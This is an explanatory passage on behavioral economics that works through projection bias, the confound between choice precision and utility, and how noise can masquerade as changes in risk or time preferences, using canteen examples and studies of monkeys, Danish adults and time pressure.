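Someone who compares her options carefully can still choose badly if she mispredicts her own tastes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give projection bias a simple formula. A person who is now in state s′, and will be in state s when she consumes c, predicts that her utility will be

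(1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

Her true utility will be u(c, s). The number α measures the strength of the bias. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she expects her tastes to stay as they are now. The halfway forecast in the earlier soup example has an α of 0.5.

Suppose α is 0.4 and, at ten, when she is full, the woman again orders lunch for one o'clock, when she will be hungry. A large lunch is worth 8 points to her when she is hungry and 1 when she is full. A small lunch is worth 6 when she is hungry and 5 when she is full. At ten, she predicts that the large lunch will be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 points and the small one 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6. She orders the small lunch, and at one o'clock she gets 2 points less than she would have from the large one.

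If she is hungry when she orders but will be full when she eats, she predicts 3.8 points for the large lunch and 5.4 for the small one. She overestimates both, but a biased forecast does harm only if it changes the decision, and she still orders the small lunch, which is the right choice.

This kind of mistake can cost more when a person buys something that lasts. Suppose a reclining chair costs 560 dollars and will last 1,000 evenings. It is worth 50 cents an evening to her on average, or 500 dollars in all, so she should not buy it. But she passes the shop on an evening when she is exhausted and the chair would be worth 80 cents to her. With α at 0.4, she expects it to be worth 62 cents on an average evening, or 620 dollars in all, and she buys it.

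On a day when she feels fresh, she would undervalue the chair instead. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that with only one chance to buy, she is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. With many chances, she will tend to buy too much, because one exhausted evening is enough for her to buy the chair, and returning it is harder than buying it.

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is too simple to cover every case. It uses a single α for every state, although someone may be better at imagining thirst than a craving for cocaine. It also uses the same α in both directions, although people may predict their hungry tastes well when full but their full tastes badly when hungry. And it assumes that people foresee which way their tastes will change, which they sometimes do not. For instance, they seem to expect to get used to noise, when it tends to irritate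 them more over time.

A person can be partly aware of the bias. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that a shopper might know she generally buys too much when hungry and still misjudge what she needs on each trip. Such a shopper would have good reason to eat before shopping.

Projection bias can also lead to addiction, but here the mistake is starting. Loewenstein and colleagues imagine a stressed student who takes up smoking and plans to stop when she graduates, because she underestimates how strong her craving will be by then. Once she is addicted, another cigarette may really be worth having, whereas in the hot mode the later cigarette can itself be a mistake.

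### Which preferences count as true?

In models of projection bias, the tastes that matter are those a person has when the good arrives. Krügel and Uhl (2023) point out in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* that economists who study present bias, a tendency to overvalue immediate satisfaction, usually take the opposite view. These economists treat the earlier plan as what the person truly wants and the later change of mind as the mistake.

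Loewenstein has argued for both views. In 1996 he wrote that people who put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom can give the next morning's misery whatever weight they think it deserves. Their plan is therefore close to what they regard as desirable, and sleeping in is the mistake. But in the 2003 model, the person who plans lunch on a full stomach is mistaken. Both views can be right if a later urge is partly a real need, which a good planner should allow for, and partly an excess, which the planner should resist. To separate the need from the excess, an economist first has to decide what the person truly wants, and in each model that is an assumption.

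| Model | What the state does | What counts as the true preference |
|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | Changes precision, and so how often she picks the worse option | The ranking given by u(x, s) in the state she chooses in |
| Tremble | Changes the chance of a random pick | The same ranking |
| Inattention | Reduces the weight she gives some features | The ranking with every feature at full weight |
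| Loewenstein's visceral factors | Raise actual value above desired value | What she regards as being in her own interest |
| Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode | Makes her take the drug regardless of preference | What she would choose in the cold mode |
| Projection bias | Pulls her forecast towards her present tastes | The tastes she will have when she consumes the good |

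## Why can the same choices fit both explanations?

Even an economist who has settled what counts as a person's true preference still has to work out, from what she chooses, whether hunger changed it. The logit rule shows why this is hard. Divide the chance that the woman at the canteen takes soup by the chance that she takes salad, and take the natural logarithm. Economists call the result the log-odds, and under the logit rule it is

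ln[P(soup)/P(salad)] = λ(s)[u(soup, s) − u(salad, s)].

Her choices depend only on the product of her precision and the utility gap, which equals the log-odds of her choosing soup. When she is full, she takes soup on 60 percent of days, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and log-odds of 0.405. When she is hungry, she takes it on 80 percent of days, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.386. The product has therefore grown by a factor of 3.42. Perhaps only the utility gap grew, or only her precision, or each grew by a factor of 1.85. The gap could even have halved, if her precision rose by a factor of 6.84.

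This is the scale confound. Watching her for more days would make the 60 and the 80 more exact, but it would not help divide the 3.42 between utility and precision.

The confound does no harm within a single state. Utility has no natural unit, so a gap of 0.405 with a precision of 1 describes the same woman as a gap of 4.05 with a precision of 0.1. Economists therefore usually set precision to 1 and estimate the utilities. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns students that precision still exists even though the data can't identify it. This matters when comparing two states, because an economist who sets precision to 1 on both full and hungry days has assumed that hunger does not affect it, and will report the whole change in her choices as a change in utility.

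### Adding a second pair of dishes

Suppose the canteen also offers rice or noodles, and she takes the rice on 55 percent of the days when she is full. If hunger raises her precision by a factor of 3.42, the log-odds for rice rise from 0.201 to 0.686, and she should take it on 66.5 percent of the days when she is hungry.

Suppose she does exactly that. A rise in precision would explain both changes, but so would hunger that magnified every difference in worth by the same factor, as with the apples and pears. Testing ten more pairs of dishes would not distinguish the two explanations if the differences in worth between those dishes were also magnified by that factor.

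Now suppose she takes the rice on only 40 percent of hungry days, which makes the log-odds −0.405. Precision can't be negative, so changing it can't turn positive log-odds negative. If the noise is symmetric, meaning she is as likely to overestimate the gap by a given amount as to underestimate it, a change in precision alone can't explain her choices.

A rise to 80 percent for rice would be harder to interpret. It would multiply the log-odds for rice by 6.9, about twice the factor for soup, so under the logit rule a single change in precision couldn't explain both. But hunger may improve precision more in harder comparisons. The prediction for rice also depends on the shape of the noise. If her misjudgements are spread evenly between fixed limits, as in the first canteen examples, the rise in precision that takes soup from 60 to 80 percent takes rice from 55 to 65 percent, rather than to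 the 66.5 percent predicted by the logit rule. Telling 65 from 66.5 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 4,000 hungry lunches.

Economists who study travel and shopping meet the same problem when they compare people. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give the example of people buying household appliances, who may care about both rebates and cheap loans. Suppose the weights buyers put on the two have a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers respond strongly to any financial incentive, which raises the correlation. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in how precisely buyers choose also raise it, because a more precise buyer seems to respond more strongly to everything. The estimate combines all these influences, and researchers cannot tell from the buyers' choices how large each one is.

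Some researchers have built models meant to separate differences in precision from differences in taste. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that these models can't do so, and that when they fit the data better, it is because they allow tastes to vary more flexibly. Hess and Rose exempt models that tie precision to something the researcher has measured, such as a feature of the person or the situation. Hours since the last meal would be one such measure. But they warn that even these models can mistake a difference in taste for a difference in precision if the researcher has left the former out.

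### Noise that may not be error

Some apparent noise comes from reasons the economist has not recorded. Suppose the woman doesn't much care what she eats when she is full, so she joins whichever queue is shorter. If nobody recorded the queue lengths, she will seem to choose carelessly when full and more precisely when hungry, although she makes no mistakes in either state.

Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, points out that someone who misjudges fixed values and someone whose tastes really vary from day to day can have the same choice frequencies. Ke proposes telling them apart by having them choose between menus.

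On days when she is full, soup is worth 1 point more to her than salad on average, and she takes salad 40 percent of the time. Suppose she can eat at a counter that sells both dishes or at one that sells only soup. If the salads are mistakes, the counter with both dishes is worth 0.4 points less to her on average, the same loss as in the earlier example. If her tastes vary, she prefers salad on the days she takes it, so the counter with both dishes is worth 0.8 points more on average, assuming the evenly spread noise of the earlier examples.

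The same idea could help with hunger. If the diner chooses salad only by mistake, the amount she would give up to have it removed should change on a hungry day. It should fall to 0.2 points if her precision has risen, and rise to 0.6 if soup has become more valuable to her. An economist would have to measure these points in something whose worth hunger doesn't change. The diner would also have to know how often she errs and how much she loses when she does, as Ke assumes, because if she mistook her misjudgements for real changes of taste, she would want to keep the salad.

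### A bias can fit any change

Systematic errors make the two explanations even harder to tell apart. Suppose she judges each dish to be worth u(x, s) + b(x, s), where b is the amount by which she overrates or underrates dish x in state s. Her choices depend only on the sum, so an economist can move any amount from one term to the other without changing the predictions.

She chose rice 55 percent of the time when full and 40 percent when hungry. Assume that precision is 1 in both states. One economist says that hunger made rice worth 0.606 points less to her relative to noodles. Another says that its worth did not change and that hunger makes her underrate it by 0.606 points. A third says that she has always liked noodles 2 points better, and that she overrates rice by 2.201 points when full and by 1.595 when hungry. All three explanations predict the same 55 and 40 percent.

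A bias can therefore explain any choices that a change in taste can. If the bias can also depend on which other dish is on offer, it can explain choices that no single utility function could, such as those of a woman who usually takes soup over salad, salad over rice, and rice over soup.

Köszegi and Rabin take seriously the fear that economists could explain any choice by adjusting the mistakes they assume, so they ask for theories of specific mistakes that apply across many situations. The claim that hunger makes the woman forget about salt meets this standard. It would be wrong if she didn't also eat more salted nuts when hungry, or if hunger affected her choice between two equally salty soups.

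The same standard applies to explanations based on taste, because economists can always redescribe a mistake as an unusual preference, such as a fondness for betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer to call that a mistake, because a mistaken belief about coins also predicts how the person will respond to bets she hasn't yet been offered. This test is less decisive with hunger, because a greater liking for salt when hungry would predict the same choices of nuts and soups as forgetting about the salt.

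Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any goals can fit any behaviour, given a suitable procedure for turning goals into actions. They argue that choosing the simplest combination of goals and procedure doesn't solve this, because a person with exactly the opposite goals, who consistently acts against them, is about as simple to describe. To infer what people want, an observer has to assume something about their goals or reasoning that their behaviour cannot show.

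### When most choices go to the worse option

Even if an economist rules out bias by assuming that the woman's errors average out to zero, the dish she usually takes may not be the one she values more.

Suppose she values salad 1 point more than soup. On four days out of five, the smell of the soup makes her overrate it by 1.5 points. On the fifth day, the soup looks unappealing and she underrates it by 6. Her errors average zero, yet she takes soup, the worse option for her, on 80 percent of days. If hunger then halved the size of her errors, she would never overrate the soup by more than 0.75 points, and she would take salad every day. The change in precision alone would switch her usual choice from soup to salad, with her utility unchanged. This is why the argument about rice and noodles had to assume symmetric noise.

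Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that errors averaging zero can produce any choice frequencies, whatever the options are worth, as long as the person chooses each option at least sometimes. They were studying a model of games in which players respond to each other with some noise. The model had closely fitted the results of many experiments, but they show that a good fit in a single game is little evidence for the model unless researchers first restrict the errors, as the logit rule does.

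*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a case where lopsided variation arises naturally. A person chooses between one dollar for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of 20 dollars. Her attitude to risk changes from day to day, and she takes the certain dollar on 60 percent of days. On those days the dollar is worth at most 0.83 points more to her than the gamble, but on other days the gamble is worth as much as 2.31 points more than the dollar. On average, the gamble is worth 0.05 points more to her, even though she usually turns it down.

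But that average depends on which outcome is set at 1 point. In the example, the certain dollar is worth 1 point every day. If winning 20 dollars were worth 1 point every day instead, she would make the same choices, but the certain dollar would be ahead on average, also by about 0.05 points. So the example shows a hidden preference for the gamble only if a point of utility means the same thing each day, and her choices can't establish that. The salad example doesn't have this problem, because there her utility stays fixed and only her errors vary.

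Nobody can observe the shape of the noise directly, so economists usually assume it is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look for evidence about the shape in how long people take to choose.

### Do hungry monkeys choose better?

Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, ran an experiment that resembles the canteen. Six marmosets, which are small monkeys, chose between two pieces of food at the ends of two compartments. The five foods (apple, banana, sweet potato, white bread and steamed cake) made ten pairs. Each monkey faced every pair twice, with the foods swapped between left and right.

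Yamada tested the monkeys on all the pairs at three levels of hunger. In the sated condition, he tested them an hour after their noon meal. In the middle condition, he tested them before it. In the hungry condition, they had also missed their morning meal and had gone about four hours without food. Each monkey made 20 choices in each condition, but only two a day, so that eating during the test would not change its hunger much.

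Yamada looked for intransitive triples, such as a monkey choosing banana over apple, apple over bread, and bread over banana. A monkey choosing at random would produce them 25 percent of the time. On average, they made up 15.8 percent of the possible triples when the monkeys were sated, 15.4 percent in the middle condition and 5.4 percent when they were hungry.

The monkeys' food rankings stayed roughly the same across hunger levels. One monkey, Dar, never chose banana at any level, while another, Kas, often did. Yamada scored each food from 0 to 8 for how often a monkey took it in each condition, and found no significant change in any monkey's scores. The monkeys chose the same food over another on both trials more often when the two foods' scores were further apart, and this rate rose more steeply with the difference in scores when they were hungry.

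These results are rough, because the study had only six monkeys and two trials for each pair. Scores in different conditions had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.53, and Yamada accepts that more trials might have revealed changes in ranking. The monkeys split 43 percent of pairs, taking each food once, in the sated condition, compared with 30 percent in the hungry condition. When split pairs and intransitive triples both become rarer, the scores must spread out as a matter of arithmetic. Yamada's figures imply that their variance was about 60 percent higher in the hungry condition than in the sated one. His own test found no significant difference in variance, but it used only 30 scores per condition. The scores seem to have spread out without much change in ranking, and both explanations predict such a spread.

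Yamada offers a version of each. Hungry monkeys may compare foods with less noise, or food may be worth more to them.

Less noise would explain both the rarer intransitive triples and the steeper curves. But some of the apparent noise in the better-fed monkeys' choices may not have been error. They made both choices for a pair within minutes, and a monkey that had just eaten banana might reasonably have wanted bread next. Yamada suggests that monkeys with plenty of energy were trying the foods again, while hungry ones stuck to what they already knew they liked. Some marmosets also prefer one side, and a monkey that always went left would split its choices in every pair. If hunger weakened any of these tendencies, the monkeys would seem more consistent without comparing foods any better.

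Food is plausibly worth more to a hungry monkey, but this alone does not predict more consistent choices. Under the logit rule, adding 5 points to the worth of every food does not affect choices, because the gaps between foods stay the same. Doubling every food's worth doubles the gaps and makes choices more consistent. Ke describes a wider family of rules, some of which give quite different results. Under one, a monkey's chance of taking a food is that food's worth divided by the combined worth of the two on offer. If they are worth 3 and 2 points, it takes the better one 60 percent of the time. Doubling both leaves the rate at 60 percent, and adding 5 points to both lowers it to 53 percent. So higher food values could make choices more consistent, less consistent or neither, depending on a rule that the experiment did not test.

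One sign that food did become more valuable is that monkeys left both foods uneaten in only 1 of 120 trials when hungry, compared with 12 of 120 in each of the sated and middle conditions. Higher food values should directly reduce such refusals, because the alternative to eating was not another food. But the scale confound applies here too. Under the logit rule, the change from eating in 90 percent of trials to eating in 99.2 percent multiplies the log-odds by 2.2, and a rise in precision could do the same. The evidence is weaker still because only three of the six monkeys ever refused to eat.

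Yamada thinks hunger probably affects both how monkeys value food and how they compare it. He also recognises that choices between foods show only how the foods rank against each other, not whether all of them have gained value, and suggests using ratings or bets to find out. The experiment is good evidence that moderate hunger doesn't make a marmoset's choices inconsistent, but much weaker evidence that hunger makes marmosets more rational.

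### What a change in precision cannot do

Some patterns in choices are harder to attribute to a change in precision. The clearest is a reversal, such as the woman usually choosing rice over noodles when she is full but noodles over rice when she is hungry. Establishing a reversal takes a lot of data, especially if the dishes are close. If she chooses rice at 40 percent of hungry lunches and 55 percent of full ones, an economist needs about 100 hungry lunches to be reasonably sure that the first rate is below half, and about 400 full ones to be reasonably sure that the second is above it. Noise that favors some dishes over others could still explain the reversal, though this is less likely if many pairs reverse and the dishes that win when she is hungry are all filling.

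Her tastes may also change without reversing any of these choices, but an economist can then look at how much of one thing she will give up for another. Suppose that on a full day she gets 1 point from an extra ladle of soup and 2 points from an extra dollar, so she will pay up to 50 cents for the ladle. If hunger triples her precision, her choices become three times as sensitive to both soup and money, and she will still pay up to 50 cents. If hunger instead makes the ladle worth 2 points, she will pay up to a dollar, whether or not her precision changes. Hess and Train make the same point about differences between people. They note that precision raises or lowers all of a person's sensitivities together, so it does not affect the ratios between them.

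An economist can find how much a customer values an extra ladle of soup relative to money by varying the price until she buys it half the time. If the noise in her choices is symmetric, that price doesn't depend on how precisely she chooses. Her precision affects only how quickly her chance of buying moves away from half as the price rises or falls. Because the half-the-time price measures relative value, a rise in it could mean that she values soup more or money less.

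Experiments with monkeys have found changes of this kind. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) offered monkeys choices between bundles of two rewards, one of which lost its appeal faster than the other as the monkeys consumed them. The monkeys' choices shifted in line with a greater loss of value for that reward. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* describes the shift as a monkey giving up less and less of the reward it still wants for one more unit of the reward it has had enough of. A change in precision alone would not have changed this rate of exchange.

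Pastor-Bernier and his co-authors also recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that responds to the value of rewards. The neurons' responses were consistent with the values implied by the monkeys' choices. This makes it more likely that satiety changed how the monkeys valued the rewards, not just how carefully they compared them.

It also helps to look at choices unrelated to the state. Suppose hunger makes the woman choose soup 80 percent of the time instead of 60, but she still chooses her favourite of two magazines 60 percent of the time. A general rise in precision should have raised both percentages. The magazines must be fairly close in value for this test to work, because if she already takes her favourite 99 percent of the time, a rise in precision could add at most one percentage point, which would be hard to detect. Even if her magazine choices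 don't change, hunger may still have made her more precise about food alone, because hungry people pay more attention to it.

These patterns count against a change in precision alone, but none of them rules out a bias. For example, a woman who forgets about salt when she is hungry may switch from salad to soup, seem willing to accept more salt for the same taste, and choose her magazines exactly as before.

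## When does extra noise look like a change in taste for risk or delay?

The woman at the canteen can start choosing less precisely without changing the price she will pay for an extra ladle of soup. Studies of risk and delay often measure taste more crudely, by counting how often people take the safer option or the earlier payment. Noise can change that count even if tastes stay the same.

Researchers often count the safe choices a person makes in a list. Each row offers a safe lottery and a risky one, and the risky one pays better as the list goes on. Someone who chooses carefully takes the safe lottery in the first rows, switches to the risky one at some point and stays with it. The more safe choices she makes, the more risk-averse she appears.

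Suppose a list has ten rows, and by her own tastes the woman should take the safe lottery in the first 2 and the risky one in the other 8. After a bad night, she picks at random in a fifth of the rows (a tremble), so she has a 10 percent chance of going wrong in any row. On average, her mistakes remove 0.2 safe choices from the first two rows and add 0.8 in the other eight, which leaves her with 2.6. She seems to have become more cautious. If her tastes called for 8 safe choices, the same mistakes would leave her with 7.4, and she would seem bolder. In general, if she should make k safe choices and picks at random with probability ε, her average count is

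k + (5 − k)ε.

Noise therefore moves her count towards 5, the middle of the list. Her count rises if the list is designed so that it would be below 5 without noise, and falls if it would be above 5.

The same happens with delay. Suppose she would give up 100 dollars today for anything above 104.75 dollars in a year. One list offers later payments of 102, 104 and so on up to 120 dollars, so she should take the 100 dollars today in 2 rows. Another list runs from 101 to 105.50 dollars in steps of 50 cents, so she should take it in 8 rows. If she picks at random in a fifth of the rows when tired, tiredness will seem to make her less patient on the first list and more patient on the second.

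### The same people on two lists

Several experiments had found that people who score lower on cognitive tests are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues suspected that these people made more mistakes, and that the lists they chose from made those mistakes look like caution. They tested this in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, a 2013 working paper that they published in 2016.

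Each lottery paid one of two amounts with equal chances. On the first list, the safe lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the risky one paid 5 crowns or an amount that rose from 60 to 220 down the list. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should switch to the risky one at the third row. The second list used different amounts, so that person should switch at the sixth row.

Most people are somewhat averse to risk. Someone with the average attitude that Andersson and colleagues estimated, who made no mistakes, would make 3 safe choices on the first list and 6 on the second. If she picked at random in a fifth of the rows, she would average 3.4 and 5.8, so she would look more risk-averse than she is on the first list and less so on the second.

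A total of 2,334 people from a random sample of Danish adults completed the first experiment in 2008, and 1,396 of them completed the second a year later. They also had ten minutes to solve up to 20 puzzles by completing patterns of symbols. People with higher puzzle scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.073) but more on the second (0.114). Among the 905 people whose answers Andersson and colleagues could use from both lists, the correlations were −0.120 and 0.084. All four correlations are weak but statistically significant.

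A difference in taste for risk can't easily explain this, because people who like risk more should take more of it on both lists. Random mistakes could explain it, but so could a tendency to switch near the middle of any list, whatever it offers. If people with low scores do this more often, the correlations will reverse in the same way, through a bias instead of noise. Switching only once doesn't rule out noise, because, as Andersson and colleagues point out, the same distortion arises if a person is unsure where to switch.

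They also fitted a model that estimates risk aversion and noise together. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, people with higher scores seemed slightly less averse to risk. When they let noise vary with the score, that link was no longer significant, and people with higher scores were less noisy. Age, by contrast, seemed unrelated to risk aversion until they let noise vary. Older people then appeared less averse to risk, so extra noise had apparently hidden a difference in taste.

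Later reviews of the research on cognitive ability mostly support this account. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined the results of many studies and reached the conclusion in their title. They add that in most tasks, random choice looks like a liking for risk. Another review, *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, found a modest link between the two in choices between gains, and none when losses were involved. No difference between studies that it examined consistently explained the results, so a small real link for gains remains possible.

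If tiredness acts like a low puzzle score, a researcher using only the first Danish list could report that tiredness makes people cautious, and one using only the second could report that it makes them bold. Using both lists helps, because the average person's total would barely move, from 9 safe choices to 9.2. But a more cautious person, who should make 5 and 7 safe choices on the two lists, would drop from 12 to 11.6, so the effects of noise on the two lists may cancel for one person but not for another.

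### How greater risk aversion can look like less

Fitting a model that includes noise does not always solve the problem. Under the logit rule, the chance of a mistake depends on the gap in utility between the options, and with the utility functions economists usually use for risk, that gap can shrink as a person becomes more risk-averse.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give the example of a gamble that pays 60 dollars with a 10 percent chance and 1 dollar otherwise. The alternative is 5 dollars for certain. They write the utility of m dollars as

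u(m) = m^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω),

or ln m when ω is 1. The number ω measures risk aversion. People with ω below 0.19 prefer the gamble, and people with a higher ω prefer the 5 dollars. The table shows how often people with different values of ω would take the gamble. The logit column assumes a precision of 1, and the last column uses a different model, explained below.

| Risk aversion ω | Certain sum as good as the gamble | Gamble's lead in utility | Takes gamble, logit rule | Takes gamble, random ω |
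|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 1.90 | 87% | 62% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | −1.27 | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | $1.11 | −0.70 | 33% | 1% |
| 3 | $1.05 | −0.43 | 39% | 0.1% |

A person with an ω of 3 values the gamble at 1.05 dollars, yet under the logit rule she gives up 5 dollars for it 39 percent of the time. At that level of risk aversion, 60 dollars is worth only 0.02 points more to her than 5 dollars. The larger amounts all have nearly the same value to her, while the noise stays the same size.

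So if stress raised the woman's ω from 0.75 to 2 and left her precision unchanged, she would be more cautious but would gamble more often, because her choices would move closer to half and half. Someone who counted her gambles would wrongly conclude that stress had made her bolder, and someone who noticed the move toward half and half might wrongly conclude that it had made her careless.

The logit rule can also leave her risk aversion undetermined. If she takes the gamble a quarter of the time and her precision is 1, her ω could be about 0.5 or about 1.2. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for every pair of gambles that cautious and bold people rank differently, under the two most common families of utility functions. Any noise that the modeller adds independently to the utility of each option will cause the same problem, not just the noise in the logit rule.

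Andersson and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the utility gap in each row by the range of utilities in that row. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this correction can fail when a pair of lotteries has more than three possible payoffs. It still works for the Danish lists, which have four in each row, because the risky lottery has both the highest and the lowest payoff in every row where risk aversion matters.

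Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is to put the noise in ω. Each time the person chooses, her ω is her usual one plus a random amount, and she takes whichever option is better at that ω. She takes the gamble only when her ω falls below 0.19, so the higher her usual ω, the less often she gambles. The last column of the table shows the result when ω varies about as much as they estimated for a sample of 253 Danish adults.

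In that sample, estimated average risk aversion was 0.66 with the logit model and 0.75 with the random-ω model. For the most cautious fifth, the estimates were further apart, at 1.46 and 1.87.

This model wrongly implies that nobody ever takes an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, such as a lottery that pays less whatever happens. To allow for such choices, Apesteguia and Ballester add a tremble, which they estimate at about 5 percent. The model treats the rest of a person's inconsistency as passing changes in taste. A researcher who found that ω varied more in tired people would still have to decide whether their tastes fluctuated or they misjudged the gambles.

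The logit rule has the same flaw for choices about delay, but it seldom matters in practice. One choice in the Danish experiment was between 3,000 crowns in a month and 3,313 crowns in 25 months. The flaw would affect that choice only for people who discounted the future by more than 425 percent a year. The two models gave almost the same average discount rate, 27 and 26 percent.

### When tastes and responses are both noisy

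Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, think that people's choices contain both preference noise, which is variation in a person's tastes, and response noise, which is slips made after the person has valued the options. A model with only response noise predicts that people will choose plainly inferior options more often than they do, while a model with only preference noise predicts that they never will.

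The two kinds of noise together can make a cautious person look bold. Bhatia and Loomes imagine someone choosing between 5 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 10 dollars or nothing. Her utility from m dollars is m to the power α, so she is averse to risk when α is below 1. Her α averages 0.9 but is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4, so she prefers the certain 5 dollars on 60 percent of occasions. Yet with a precision of 1 under the logit rule, she takes the coin toss 53 percent of the time. When α is near 1.4, the toss is ahead by about 3 units of utility and she rarely picks the wrong option, but when α is below 1, the toss is never more than about 0.66 units behind, so she often takes it by mistake.

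Suppose a woman, when calm, has a steady α of 0.95 and takes the coin toss 47 percent of the time. Stress lowers her average α to 0.9 and makes it vary as in the example, and she now takes the toss 53 percent of the time. She looks bolder, although her tastes have become more cautious on average. Estimates from a fitted model can be wrong in the same way if the model allows only for response noise. In Bhatia and Loomes's simulations, such models made very cautious people look less cautious than they were, and made people who were neutral about risk look averse to it.

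The same problem affects research on how people weigh probabilities. Bhatia and Loomes consider someone who weighs them correctly on average but whose weights vary. She will usually choose a 1 percent chance of $10 over 10 cents, but $9.90 over a 99 percent chance of $10. Psychologists usually take this pattern to mean that a person gives too much weight to small chances. Bhatia and Loomes therefore question a range of published findings, including one that stress changes how people weigh probabilities. A study that compares stressed and calm people can't exclude their explanation unless it also estimates how much each group's tastes vary.

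### Estimating taste and noise together

Some experiments were designed to separate extra noise from a change in taste. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, had people make decisions while doing an n-back, a memory task in which a person says whether each item matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier. Three experiments covered risky choices, choices between earlier and later payments, and decisions that involved another player. In all three, the extra mental load reduced people's consistency more than it changed their preferences.

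In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (2021), Olschewski and Rieskamp used a similar method to study hurried decisions. Earlier studies disagreed on whether time pressure makes people more cautious, less cautious or neither. In the first experiment, 43 current and former students chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with 2 seconds. They took the riskier gamble 36 percent of the time when they had 30 seconds and 40 percent of the time when they had 2.

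Olschewski and Rieskamp took the utility of a gamble to be

average payoff + β × standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how spread out the payoffs are. A negative β means that the person dislikes risk, and its size shows how much average payoff she will give up to reduce the spread by one unit. Like the price of a ladle of soup, this rate of exchange does not depend on her precision. The researchers could estimate it because the gambles differed in average payoff as well as in spread.

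They estimated an average β of −0.39 and found no clear difference between the rushed and unrushed choices. But the noise rose from 0.15 to 0.32 on the model's scale under time pressure. That increase alone raises the share of people taking the riskier gamble from 30 to 40 percent if its utility is 0.08 lower than the alternative's, and reduces the share from 70 to 60 percent if its utility is 0.08 higher. The raw choices in a second experiment, with 60 students, showed this pattern. Under time pressure, the students took the riskier gamble more often when it was a very bad deal and less often when it was a very good one. A greater liking for risk should have made them take it more often in both cases.

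The second experiment also included pairs of gambles in which one was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, students chose it 3.3 percent of the time without time pressure and 9.7 percent with it. When the worse gamble was the safer one, the figures were 16.8 and 22.5 percent. Both kinds of mistake were more common under time pressure, which a shift towards risk would not explain.

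The evidence for extra noise is therefore strong, but the evidence that tastes stayed the same is weaker. The first experiment cannot rule out a change in β of up to 0.18, almost half its size. The second lowers that limit to about 0.12, compared with an average β of −0.57. The model also assumes that a unit of average payoff is worth the same to a person whether or not she is rushed. Because of the scale confound, the model would estimate more noise if she cared less about the money when rushed.

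Some people may also have changed their method of choosing. Olschewski and Rieskamp tested whether participants compared one payoff at a time, for example by looking first at the worst outcomes, instead of weighing everything together. In the first experiment, the estimated share comparing one payoff at a time rose from 4 to 23 percent under time pressure. The other participants still chose less consistently when rushed, even in a model that allowed for this change.

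### A liking for certainty

A simple rule such as "take the sure thing" can also look like a taste. Suppose that 80 percent of the time, someone chooses 8 dollars for certain over an 80 percent chance of 10 dollars. Both chances are then cut to a quarter of their size, leaving her to choose between a 25 percent chance of 8 dollars and a 20 percent chance of 10 dollars. If she maximises expected utility, the utility gap between the options also falls to a quarter, and under the logit rule she will take the safer option only 59 percent of the time.

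A person can seem to have a special liking for certainty when noise explains the change in her choices. But if she prefers the safer option, this kind of response noise can't make her choose it less than 50 percent of the time, and in many experiments most people switch to the riskier option once neither is certain. Bhatia and Loomes show that adding preference noise can produce even this majority switch.

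In *Noise and Bias*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) looked for a way to distinguish noise from a rule such as taking the sure thing. They estimated each participant's utility function from one set of lottery choices and used it to identify errors in another. If people are only noisy, their error rate should change smoothly as a sure payment goes from slightly worse than the lottery to slightly better. If they also tend to take the sure payment, they will make many errors when it is slightly worse and far fewer when it is slightly better, so the error rate should jump where the two options are equal in utility. They found such a jump, and also found that errors were more common when the options were close in utility, which suggests that both noise and a rule affected choices.

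The same test could be useful for studying tiredness. If tired people rely more on the rule, the jump should be larger when they are tired. If they are only noisier, they should make more errors on both sides of the jump.

### Why a score of zero is ambiguous

Some research on sleep loss uses a measure that can't separate indifference to risk from random choice. Dickinson, Brookes and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of self-selected short sleep on monetary risk taking*, asked 100 adults to choose between pairs of gambles with the same average payoff but different amounts of risk. Each person's score was the share of safer choices minus the share of riskier ones. Dickinson and colleagues treat a score of zero as risk neutrality, but someone who chose by coin toss would also average zero.

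Dickinson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which McKenna and colleagues kept people awake for 23 hours and gave them nearly the same task. Rested people usually play safe with gains and take risks with losses. Sleep-deprived people took more risks with gains and fewer with losses, so their risk scores for gains and losses both moved towards zero. Dickinson and colleagues suggest that lack of sleep may make people less sensitive to risk, but more random choice would also have moved both scores towards zero.

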